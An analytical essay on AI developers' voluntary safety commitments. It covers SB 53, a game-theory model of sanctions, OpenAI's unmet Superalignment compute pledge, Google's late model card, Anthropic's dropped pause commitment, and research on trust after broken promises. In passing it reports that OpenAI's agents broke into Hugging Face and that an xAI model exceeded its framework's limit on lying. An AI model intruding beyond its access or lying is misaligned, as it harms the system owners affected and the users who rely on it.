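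A defender of SB 53 can reply that a legal minimum can coexist with more ambitious voluntary goals. Before 2026, no statute of this kind required Anthropic to follow any of its safety policies. Now it must follow its separate, thinner framework, and it can still aim higher in its Responsible Scaling Policy and Frontier Safety Roadmap. The framework is disappointing only compared with a law that would have bound Anthropic to its more demanding policy, and Anthropic might not have endorsed such a law or kept the policy as demanding.

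The law also partly covers the voluntary policy. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If Anthropic claimed to be following its Responsible Scaling Policy when it knew it was not, the Attorney General could sue over the claim, though not over the breach itself. This lets a developer set high goals and fail to reach them, provided it is honest about the failure.

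The weakness of the reply is that developers write the minimum too. Gallagher prefers the accounting model, in which an expert body writes the standards for American companies and a federal regulator oversees that body. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, under which the government would decide what results it wants and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Dean Ball, whom she quotes as a dissenter, thinks SB 53 may be stronger for prescribing so little, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know the best standards. His concern applies more to detailed technical rules than to, say, a requirement that an outsider check whether a company followed its framework.

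Even the present minimum may not last. Federal law can override SB 53, and in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement to have a safety framework. A draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting leaked in October. It would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53. Anthropic soon said it would revise the wording, and Amodei has since said that federal law should set minimum requirements that states can add to.

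### A model of commitments with sanctions

Another way to avoid punishing ambition is to let developers choose whether to commit, and to penalise only those that commit and then cheat. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this arrangement with a mathematical model of a race between two developers.

In each round a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs money and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work is free and proceeds at a higher speed, s. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and developers who tie share it. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability d, the chance of a disaster.

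If both developers work safely, they earn the prize at the normal rate. If both work unsafely, they finish s times as fast but keep the prize only with probability 1 − d. Leaving aside the small costs and earnings of each round, safety is better for the pair when

1 > s(1 − d), or d > 1 − 1/s.

A single developer has different incentives. Safe work wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe work wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, at the higher speed and with the risk of disaster. If the developer considers both kinds of rival equally likely, safety pays only when

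½ > 1½ × s(1 − d), or d > 1 − 1/(3s).

When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, both developers would be better off if both worked safely, but each is tempted not to. Below 33 percent, risk-taking is beneficial in the model because the faster progress outweighs the occasional disaster.

Han and colleagues simulated 100 developers that tended to copy the most successful strategies. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, punishing all unsafe work also suppressed risk-taking below the lower of two risk thresholds, where it is useful in the model. They then let developers commit to safety before the race and sanctioned only those that committed and worked unsafely. Honest risk-takers, who made no commitment, now did best when the risk was low, and safe developers did best when it was higher. Between the thresholds,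 combining commitments with sanctions worked better than sanctions alone if punishment was not very efficient. The results were similar whether the rival or an outside institution punished violators. When punishing did too much harm to the punisher, some developers committed and then cheated.

The sanction in the model is much harsher than a fine under SB 53. In the main example, it cuts a cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheater falls behind a safe rival. A court would have to delay a developer's work for a long time to match this. In the model, others can also tell who has cheated, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex led to a dispute about what the developer had committed to do. Refusing to commit also has a downside in the model, because developers that are willing to commit work safely only if their rival commits too. SB 53 creates no such downside for a developer that writes an undemanding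 framework.

Developers in the model can't revise their commitments or choose how ambitious to make them, so the model does not test whether sanctions lead companies to commit to less. Its most important assumption for AI safety is that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Suppose each disaster also did the public harm worth nine times the prize. Unsafe work would then be worse overall whenever the risk of disaster exceeded about 3 percent, but each developer would still be tempted to work unsafely at risks of up to 78 percent. At a risk of 10 percent, developers that honestly declined to commit would do well in the model while endangering everyone else, and only a rule that also bound developers without commitments would stop them.

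## Public pressure when a commitment is abandoned

A developer that drops a commitment without breaking any law may still have to answer to the people who took it seriously. Defenders of ambitious commitments count this as an advantage, because they expect staff, journalists and campaigners to object loudly enough to make the developer restore part of the commitment.

Public pressure works only if someone notices that the developer has abandoned its commitment, someone objects, the objection harms something the developer cares about, and the harm is large enough to change its conduct. Even if each step has an 80 percent chance of happening once the previous one has, all four happen only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴).

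### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly specialised chips. Teams at an AI company compete for it, so the commitment was ambitious unless OpenAI would have used that much on the problem anyway.

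Outsiders could not see how OpenAI divided its chips, and they learned that something was wrong only after ten months, through a leak. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. By then the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

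People did object, and OpenAI lost staff. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Kahn counts at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months, and in August Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a person) had left. Not all of them left because of the compute. The departures also removed the people best placed to demand that compute. Kahn's sources say that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share.

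This pressure does not seem to have produced the promised compute. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and pledged rigorous testing and strong security, with more emphasis on models already in development. The team had been set up to do a different kind of work. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker finding that the team had received only about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

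Another complaint about OpenAI that month had a better result. Vox reported that the company's exit agreements let it take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he was embarrassed and that OpenAI was already changing the paperwork. Deleting a clause is cheaper than providing chips and easier to check, since former employees can see whether the company has done it but only insiders can count chips.

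The wording of the commitment made it even harder to enforce. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether the 20 percent meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, the team was on schedule when OpenAI disbanded it, although the company would have had to provide the remaining 14 to 17 percent in the final year. OpenAI had also committed the compute to the problem rather than to one team, and the four-year period runs until July 2027. A commitment to give the team a stated number of chips each quarter might have provided much less compute, but OpenAI would have had fewer excuses for breaking it.

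### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a document explaining how the developer built and tested the model. Ten months earlier, in Seoul, Google had committed to publicly report its models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outsiders such as government institutes had helped test them.

Anyone who looked for the model card could see that it was missing. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported its absence about two weeks after the release. Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it would publish its safety test results at the full launch. But, as TIME points out, it had already offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and a 17-page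 version on 28 April. The longer version mentioned outside testers without naming them.

The campaign group PauseAI held a protest and organised an open letter, which 60 British parliamentarians had signed by the time it appeared on 29 August. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* says that the late report violated the spirit of one commitment, and that Google explicitly violated another by refusing to say whether governments had tested the model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the letter called on Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their tests.

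Google denied breaking any commitment but answered the question about governments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and admitted that the institute had received the model only after the public release. Google had not answered an earlier press question on the subject, so the letter probably helped to get an answer.

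Google did better with its next major release. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out in November, and The Stack's *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform* linked to it on launch day. A reader commenting on a review by thezvi welcomed the change but complained that Google still did not name its outside testers. The letter may be only partly responsible for the improvement, because new legal disclosure requirements were also approaching in Europe and California.

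The improvement did not last. In February 2026 Google upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer, without publishing new safety results. Gallagher reports that the company first said its tests of an older model covered the upgrade, and later that it had run additional tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which appears to be the model the upgraded mode had been using. The model card for 3.1 only briefly summarized the tests for dangerous capabilities.

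Even a temporary change is more than the Superalignment team's supporters won, but Google's commitment was much easier to keep. The company said it had already run the tests, so publishing the results on time would have taken some staff time and perhaps caused embarrassment.

### The reaction to version 3.0

Anthropic itself announced the end of its pause commitment, and the news reached well beyond people who follow AI policy. *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, in the video game magazine PC Gamer, said the new policy fell far short of the old one. The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* called the change a "dramatic shift". PC Gamer also quoted Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense when competitors were "blazing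 ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* noted that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

Specialists were divided, and some had mixed feelings. Williams and Freund describe their first reaction as "rather negative", though they ended up preferring the change to the alternatives. Even thezvi, who considered the commitment broken, gave Anthropic credit for its openness. That credit was reasonable, but it reduces public pressure, because critics who want companies to admit when they abandon a commitment have a reason to punish an admission less harshly than a cover-up.

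Anthropic was also in the news that day for holding firm on its limits on military use of its models. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until the end of the week to relax them. The Indian Express article covered both this pressure and the restraint Anthropic had given up.

Some customers may have left Anthropic over the policy, but too few to visibly slow its growth. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, put its revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, and by the third quarter it was earning at more than three times that rate. Anthropic lost goodwill most clearly among its former supporters. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported in November that the company faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it "once counted as its closest ally".

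The criticism did not bring the pause commitment back that spring. Anthropic published version 3.1 on 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, and kept the section of industry-wide recommendations where it had moved its most demanding safeguards. In the autumn, Anthropic moved closer to the old commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's roadmap of 19 October included a plan for a policy on how fast AI development should go. Scripps News reports that when Amodei announced the delay to the next model's training on 30 November, he also said Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

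Holding back models until safeguards catch up is much of what the old policy required, but a decision about the next few models is easier to end than a standing rule. February's headlines probably didn't cause a decision made nine months later. In between, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, six companies signed the White House accord and Anthropic listed its shares. Continuing criticism from safety researchers may have contributed to the decision.

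Anthropic's share price rose on the news of the six-week delay, according to Nolan. Karnofsky had expected a unilateral pause under the old policy to hurt the company badly. He had in mind a pause of years, and a one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not treat the short delay as a disaster.

### Emissions targets that ended in 2020

Reporters and campaigners watch AI companies closely, but most corporate commitments get much less attention. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) found this among 1,041 companies with targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. The study took its targets from CDP, an organisation that collects companies' own climate reports, and included only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either a company's direct emissions or the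 emissions from the energy it bought.

| Outcome of the 2020 target | Companies | Share | Companies whose outcome the press covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it without meeting it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) cites Finland's national airline, Finnair. Its financial statements for 2020 did not mention its 2020 target, which it had replaced with new ones for 2025 and 2045.

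Some of the companies whose targets disappeared had done well and moved on to harder goals, but 63 percent of those whose results Jiang and colleagues could calculate would have missed their targets. If the same share applies to all 320, about 202 companies concealed a failure, more than twice the 88 that reported one. On that estimate, the press covered 3 of about 290 failures, or roughly 1 percent. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020.

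Jiang and colleagues found that, on average, companies that missed their targets saw no significant reaction in their share prices, no significant worsening in the tone of their media coverage or their environmental ratings, and no significant increase in environmental proposals from shareholders. Announcing the targets, however, had improved both the tone of coverage and the ratings. Companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which may mean that some had noticed how little a target committed them to.

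The three failures that reached the press were at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and all three companies had admitted them in their own reports. Around the time of the articles, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8 percent and FedEx's by 4.2 percent after allowing for other influences, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to prove that the articles caused this. Still, Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish companies that admit failing more than those that hide it. The AI cases fit that worry loosely. Anthropic's announcement brought critical headlines at once, while OpenAI avoided them for ten months by saying nothing.

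Companies with ambitious targets were no more likely to report missing them. Jiang and colleagues also found that the ratings firm MSCI gave lower environmental scores to companies that missed unambitious targets than to companies that met theirs, but they found no such penalty for missing ambitious targets. Ambition therefore seemed to protect companies that failed, but this was one of many comparisons in the study and could easily be chance.

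AI developers may face more scrutiny than the companies in the study. There are few leading developers, and the Midas Project keeps a public record of changes to their safety policies, so it would be hard for one of them to drop a published commitment unnoticed. Attention seems to help, since companies in the study with more press coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and let fewer disappear. But the Midas Project's record only covers published policies. For commitments about how a company divides its chips or guards its weights, outsiders depend on the company to report the result, as they do for emissions targets.

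### Voters and customers

Experiments on voters give more reason for hope about public pressure. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the penalty leaders face at home when they back down from a public threat or commitment. For *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz asked more than a thousand American adults to read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the US president stays out. In another, the president says American forces will push the invaders back but never sends them. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat. Lotem Bassan-Nygate and colleagues later repeated the experiment in seven democracies, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, and found similar results.

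Tomz's comparison is very close to the one between a broken ambitious commitment and a kept modest one. One president promises nothing and stays out of a conflict, while the other promises a great deal and then stays out too. People preferred the one who had promised nothing. But an ambitious AI commitment may leave some safety work behind when it fails, and the president's empty threat leaves nothing comparable, so the experiment measures only the reaction to backing down.

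In a later experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012) found that presidents lose much less support for backing down from a threat if they say that new information changed their minds. Anthropic defended version 3.0 similarly, arguing that competition and politics had not developed as it had hoped. Another experiment, by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger (2016), found that part of the penalty is for making the threat at all, since some people dislike threats of force whether or not the president carries them out. A developer's investors might likewise dislike a pause commitment from the start and be relieved when the developer drops it.

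These results are compatible with the emissions study because Tomz told his participants that the president had backed down, whereas the public heard about almost none of the missed emissions targets. In politics, an opposition party has a strong incentive to tell voters about a broken promise, but a rival AI company has less to gain from publicising one if its own commitments are weaker.

Customers also give up more than voters do when they punish a broken commitment. Disapproving of a president in a survey takes no effort, and voting for the opposition takes little. A company that has built its software around Claude would have to rebuild it to switch, and the alternative might come from a developer that never made a pause commitment. Many customers would even benefit from a broken pause commitment, because they would get a better model sooner, while much of the added risk would fall on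 other people. Voters, by contrast, may feel that a president who backs down has damaged their own country's reputation.

Staff are in some ways more like voters. They often know about a failure before anyone else, and a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. But the researchers who resigned from OpenAI gave up their influence inside the company.

### Whether a modest commitment would have drawn any scrutiny

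Google's experience suggests that critics can use a broken modest commitment too, contrary to what the argument from public pressure assumes. Reporting the results of tests it had already run was a modest commitment, but breaking it led to press coverage, a protest and a letter from 60 parliamentarians. Gallagher also criticises xAI, whose safety framework is weak, for releasing a model that exceeded the framework's own numerical limit on lying. Outsiders could check both of these commitments, but almost none of OpenAI's far more ambitious 20 percent commitment.

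A developer that keeps a modest commitment avoids this kind of pressure. Suppose Anthropic had committed in 2023 only to test its models and publish some of the results. In February 2026 it would have had no pause commitment to drop, and it could have kept building models as it did, without the headlines. The public would have lost an occasion to argue about whether Anthropic should ever stop. That argument was worth having, but it led to few identifiable changes in the months that followed.

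Critics seem to pay extra attention to developers that promise more. Gallagher calls Anthropic's case the most important of those she discusses, "not because it's the worst", and PC Gamer could write about a defining safety promise only because Anthropic had made one. After Google's Deep Think upgrade, Nathan Calvin of Encode complained of "really bad incentives" if companies that disclose risks face scrutiny while those that disclose nothing do not. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* and agrees that Anthropic and OpenAI deserve praise for doing better, even where they fall short.

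Critics also choose their targets for other reasons. When PauseAI targeted Google, xAI had published no safety report for its Grok 4 model, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with its first model card. The director of PauseAI's British branch told TIME that the group chose Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Companies that promise little are sometimes criticized too. The Future of Life Institute gave its lowest grades on safety frameworks to companies with weak ones or none.

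Criticism can discourage ambition even when each complaint is fair. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, who has studied voluntary commitments in other industries, argues that it is hard to make safety frameworks attractive to companies if critics call them meaningless as soon as they appear. The same reader thinks critics underestimate how much a company loses by abandoning one, since it looks hypocritical to its own employees and has to dismantle the teams and procedures it built to comply. If so, some of the pressure to keep an ambitious commitment comes from inside the company and doesn't depend on press coverage.

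## Trust, and the credibility of later commitments

Public anger at a developer that breaks a commitment fades, but people may go on doubting what the developer tells them. A broken commitment can let down the people who relied on it, make the developer's next commitment harder to believe, and make people doubt other developers' commitments. One harm can occur without the others. A researcher who took a job because of a commitment has been let down even if she still believes the company's next one. A government official who never relied on the commitment may still decide not to trust any developer's commitments.

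### People who relied on Anthropic's policy

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, says in an exchange that thezvi reprints that Anthropic benefited from people's belief in its policy. He says the company and its staff used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary if-then commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. He also thought it plausible that the commitments had helped attract safety-minded investors, but could not confirm it.

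Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, answered each point. He expected that some staff had used the policy against critics, though he thought Hubinger's much-quoted remarks were a poor example. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment and regretted any responsibility he bore for that. He disagreed about regulation, because the company had meant its policy to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules worked. He would not discuss fundraising, except to say that Anthropic's first major investment round came well before the policy.

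Thomas also admitted that in 2023 and 2024, much of the first policy's text and many employees' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those who had acted poorly. Such an admission from a current employee is better evidence than a critic's memory, but it doesn't show how many people changed their plans because of the policy, or what they would have done otherwise.

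Staff also knew more than outsiders about how long the commitment might last. According to Thomas, they could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, and drafts close to the final text for at least three months before its release. The board approved the change only shortly before publication, so Anthropic could fairly say it had nothing definite to announce. But someone who turned down another job in late 2025 because of the pause commitment lacked information that her future colleagues had. A public note that the commitment was under review would have helped her, even if nobody yet knew the result.

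The public may gain when people rely on a commitment that is later broken. An engineer who joined Anthropic because of its safety policy might have built safeguards that now protect millions of people. Even so, the engineer might have preferred to do the same work elsewhere. A modest commitment would have let down fewer people, but it would also have given fewer people a reason to join.

#### The frontier of AI capabilities

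Some people say this was the second time Anthropic had let them down. Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong with Habryka, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company had committed not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, meaning it would not be the one to make the most advanced models more capable. They offered this as a reason to worry less about Anthropic. He says the scaling policy later replaced it as the reason to worry less, and then the company gave that up too.

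Mowshowitz also had the impression that Anthropic intended to stay behind the frontier. By April 2026 he considered Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, clearly at the frontier. He concedes that Anthropic may never have strictly promised to stay behind, and that the assurance may have grown as people repeated it. But he says the company should have known that people believed it and were basing major life decisions on it. He saw no sign that anyone had corrected them.

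The evidence about the frontier is weaker than the evidence about the pause. Anthropic published the pause commitment, whereas Habryka acknowledges that most of the evidence about the frontier comes from private conversations and looks ambiguous to outsiders. Robert Long, who commented on both disputes, suggested that in each case Anthropic benefited from giving a strong impression that went beyond what its official position strictly supported. Thomas thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier helped recruitment significantly more than the policy did. If he is right, some people who now feel misled about the pause may have relied mainly on the vaguer assurance about the frontier.

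### How much one breach should change an observer's mind

A simple example shows how a broken commitment affects belief in the next one. Suppose there are two types of developer. Firm developers keep costly commitments 90 percent of the time, and flexible ones keep them 30 percent of the time. An observer is 60 percent sure that a particular developer is firm. She therefore expects it to keep a costly commitment with probability

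0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66.

The developer then breaks one. A firm developer would do this 10 percent of the time and a flexible one 70 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, puts the chance that the developer is firm at

(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.34,

or about 18 percent. The chance that it will keep its next costly commitment falls from 66 percent to about 41 percent.

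Circumstances can excuse part of the failure. Suppose conditions were hard enough that firm developers would fail half the time, while flexible ones would still fail 70 percent of the time. The observer's confidence that the developer is firm then falls only to 0.30/0.58, or about 52 percent. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, made roughly this defence of version 3.0 when he said the company had misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now.

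| What the observer sees | Confidence that the developer is firm | Expected chance that it keeps its next costly commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 60% | 66% |
| It keeps a costly commitment | 82% | 79% |
| It breaks a costly commitment | 18% | 41% |
| It breaks one in conditions where firm developers fail half the time | 52% | 61% if conditions ease, 40% if they don't |
| It keeps a cheap commitment that both types keep equally often | 60% | 66% |

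The fourth row shows that blaming circumstances doesn't make a developer's next commitment more credible if the same pressures continue. An observer who accepts the excuse still thinks fairly well of the developer's character, but she should expect it to keep that commitment only 40 percent of the time, which is no better than if she had rejected the excuse. Anthropic says that competition and the lack of regulation made the pause commitment unworkable. Anyone who agrees should ask which of its current commitments would survive if those conditions continue.

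Making easy commitments is the safest way for a developer to look reliable, but an observer may learn nothing when the developer keeps them. If, as in the last row, firm and flexible developers both publish their test results 95 percent of the time, publishing them is no evidence of which type a developer is. Breaking an easy commitment can tell the observer much more. If firm developers keep one 99 percent of the time and flexible developers 90 percent, keeping it raises the observer's confidence that a developer is firm only from 60 to 62 percent, while breaking it lowers that confidence to 13 percent. Her confidence falls further than it does after a developer breaks the more demanding commitment, because a firm developer has so little reason to break an easy one.

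Ambitious commitments also help an observer tell firm developers from flexible ones, an advantage their critics tend to overlook. Before the developer keeps or breaks its commitment, the observer should expect her confidence that it is firm to stay at 60 percent on average, since it will rise to 82 percent with probability 0.66 and fall to 18 percent with probability 0.34. A developer would rather avoid the risk of being found out, but the public is better off knowing that a flexible developer is flexible, especially before its models become very dangerous. The harm comes when a firm developer breaks its commitment through bad luck and people stop believing it, which accounts for about one breach in six in the original example.

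These calculations assume that the observer knows how often each type keeps its word. Nobody knows these rates for AI developers, and people who disagree about Anthropic often assume different ones. They also count different events. Someone who thinks Anthropic broke two independent costly commitments, one on the frontier and one on pausing, would lower her confidence from 60 percent to 3 percent. Someone who counts only the pause would lower it to 18 percent, or to 52 percent if she also accepts Bowman's defence.

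### Experiments on broken promises

Psychologists have tested how people react to broken promises, usually with students and small sums of money. Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley published one set of experiments in 2014. Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley works, describes an experiment in which 60 undergraduates could earn money by solving up to 40 puzzles. They didn't have time to solve them all, so each student had a helper who promised to solve ten. The researchers had secretly told the helpers to solve five, ten or fifteen.

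Students were much happier when a helper kept a promise to solve ten puzzles than when the helper broke it, but they were no happier when the helper solved fifteen. A chart in Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* shows their happiness at about −3 after a broken promise, 4 after a kept one and 3 after an exceeded one, on a scale from −5 to 5. The students also thought that helpers who solved fifteen had worked no harder than those who solved ten.

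According to Government Executive (2014), Gneezy and Epley found the same pattern when people imagined a friend promising to comment on a paper and when they recalled real promises. In an abstract reposted by CME Outfitters, they suggest that people overvalue kept promises rather than undervalue exceeded ones. Gneezy told Time that people do give credit for exceeding an expectation, but not for exceeding a promise, because they treat a promise as a social contract.

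This favours the modest commitment if the aim is trust. A developer that commits to ten units of safety work and does ten can expect about as much goodwill as one that commits to ten and does fifteen. That is a weakness for safety, because goodwill gives the developer little incentive to do the extra five. The experiment also leaves out the most relevant comparison, because all the helpers made the same promise. Nobody promised twenty puzzles and solved fifteen, which would have broken the promise but earned the students more money than a kept promise of ten.

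#### Trust after deception

In *Promises and lies*, Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006) studied what happens after a promise is broken. They had 262 people, nearly all aged 19 to 22, play seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. In each round the player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then chose how much to return, so a player who trusted the partner would pass.

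The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Half the players received a false promise of $12 before each of the first two rounds. Before the third round, each player received an apology, a promise that the partner would always return $9 from then on, both, or neither.

Players whose partner had taken the money without promising anything mostly recovered their trust after a few fair rounds, but those whose partner had also lied did not. Among players who received no promise or apology before the third round, the lies reduced the estimated long-run chance of passing by 37 percentage points. Apart from the promises, the partner had behaved identically in both cases, so the lasting damage came from breaking them.

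The experiment also measured directly how much people believed a later promise. Without earlier lies, the promise before the third round raised the chance of passing in that round by 58 percentage points. After the lies, its effect was 51 points smaller, leaving about 7. The apology had no significant effect in either case.

But people were slow to become suspicious. The deceived players had already seen one promise of $12 produce nothing, yet in the second round their partner's new promise still made them about 35 points more likely to pass than players who had received no message. Similarly, Bloom says people accepted the scaling policy as a reason to trust Anthropic after the assurance about the frontier had failed. If the parallel holds, people will be less willing to believe the third assurance.

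The parallel is imperfect because the partner's early promises were lies, whereas few people accuse Anthropic of having planned in 2023 to drop its pause commitment. Schweitzer and colleagues define deception as intentional, so a sincere promise that someone later abandons might do less damage. On the other hand, their players were strangers and learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money, which makes trust easier to rebuild. A researcher who left Anthropic in anger would see much less of its later good behaviour. The apology in the game also offered no explanation or compensation, either of which might have helped.

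### Rebuilding trust after a breach

In the example with firm and flexible developers, a developer that has just broken a demanding commitment can recover by keeping others like it. Keeping one raises the observer's confidence from 18 to 39 percent, and keeping a second raises it to 66 percent, so it takes about two kept commitments to make up for a broken one. Keeping easy commitments doesn't help, however many there are, as long as flexible developers keep them just as often as firm ones.

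Anthropic soon had a chance to show that it would keep a costly commitment. In early 2026 it refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, despite Hegseth's deadline, and kept its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The refusal put at risk the kind of government work for which other companies had relaxed their own restrictions. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic deserves real credit for this, even from people who consider the stand unwise.

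An observer should be cautious about inferring from Anthropic's keeping this commitment that it would also keep a commitment to pause. The commitment covered only a few uses of the models, and Anthropic could keep it by refusing them. A pause would require the company to keep refusing for months or years while competitors moved ahead. A company may also care more about autonomous weapons than about the pace of AI development, in which case keeping the first commitment is weak evidence that it would keep the second. Mowshowitz has more hope for a company that takes a stand now than for one that says it will take a stand later.

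Anthropic's refusal also complicates the case against modest commitments. If its leaders would have refused those terms on principle without the written limits, the limits changed little and were modest in that sense. Yet keeping them required sacrifice once the government objected. A developer can therefore build trust by keeping narrow commitments, but only if events make them hard to keep.

Williams and Freund think Anthropic's chances of regaining trust depend on whether it follows its new policy. They would also like it to commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, and to require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They describe these measures as relatively cheap. That makes them easier to keep and useful for accountability, but keeping them would do little to show that Anthropic would honour a commitment that threatened its business.

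Mowshowitz wrote in April that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would say publicly that he had been wrong. The six-week training delay announced in November is the right kind of evidence, though six weeks is short compared with the pauses the old policy might have required.

### Doubts about other developers

People may also conclude from one company's breach that voluntary commitments in general are unreliable. In the example, suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that 80 percent or 40 percent of developers are firm. When one developer breaks a costly commitment, she considers the lower figure more likely. Her estimate of the chance that another developer is firm falls from 60 to 53 percent, and her estimate of the chance that it will keep a costly commitment falls from 66 to 62 percent.

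The developer that broke its commitment lost 25 points, while each other developer lost 4. If there are eight others, they lost about 34 points in total, more than the developer that broke its commitment, even though they did nothing wrong.

Anthropic's decision may have had a larger effect than this because many people considered it the most careful company. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't, and thinks the change makes it harder for AI companies to coordinate with each other and with governments. A joint pause depends heavily on trust because each company must believe that the others have stopped. Companies that no longer accept each other's word would need inspections, which take longer to arrange.

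Yudkowsky goes further and says that, as far as he can recall, AI companies have always gone back on promises to do something safe but expensive later. His one partial exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for his company DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board. Yudkowsky says Hassabis kept his side of the deal but Google did not. Yudkowsky is relying on his own memory, and broken promises are easier to remember than kept ones.

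Some loss of trust in the industry may be healthy. The journalist Garrison Lovely credited Anthropic for standing up to the government but concluded from the end of its pause commitment that self-regulation is a "farce". If voluntary commitments fail under pressure, lawmakers who stop relying on them are more likely to write rules that hold. Losing trust does more harm if lawmakers have no time to act, or if companies that would have kept a joint agreement no longer try to make one.

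### Whether candour protects trust

Defenders of version 3.0 argue that Anthropic protected trust by openly dropping a commitment it was not going to keep. Williams and Freund considered two alternatives and thought both were worse. Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or it could have used its escape clause and been tempted to understate the risk its models added.

The comparison with the escape clause is persuasive. A company that slants its risk assessments to avoid formally breaking a commitment gives people reason to doubt its science as well as its policies. But candour looks better here partly because Williams and Freund already thought a real pause was unlikely. Someone who had relied on the pause would be better served by honesty about abandoning it than by concealment, but she would still get less than Anthropic had led her to expect.

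Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic was right to be open, but he doesn't think this cancels its obligations. He thinks a developer that breaks a promise for good reasons must still accept the consequences. Habryka agrees that people should still hold the company accountable, though he thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it.

Nobody could take Anthropic to court over the pause commitment, so the main deterrent to dropping it was the expectation that people would be angry. If a good explanation removed that anger, a developer could benefit from an ambitious commitment for years and then drop it by publishing an explanation. Karnofsky has treated the angry reaction as further evidence that rigid commitments are a mistake, while Mowshowitz replies that the anger was the means of enforcing the commitment.

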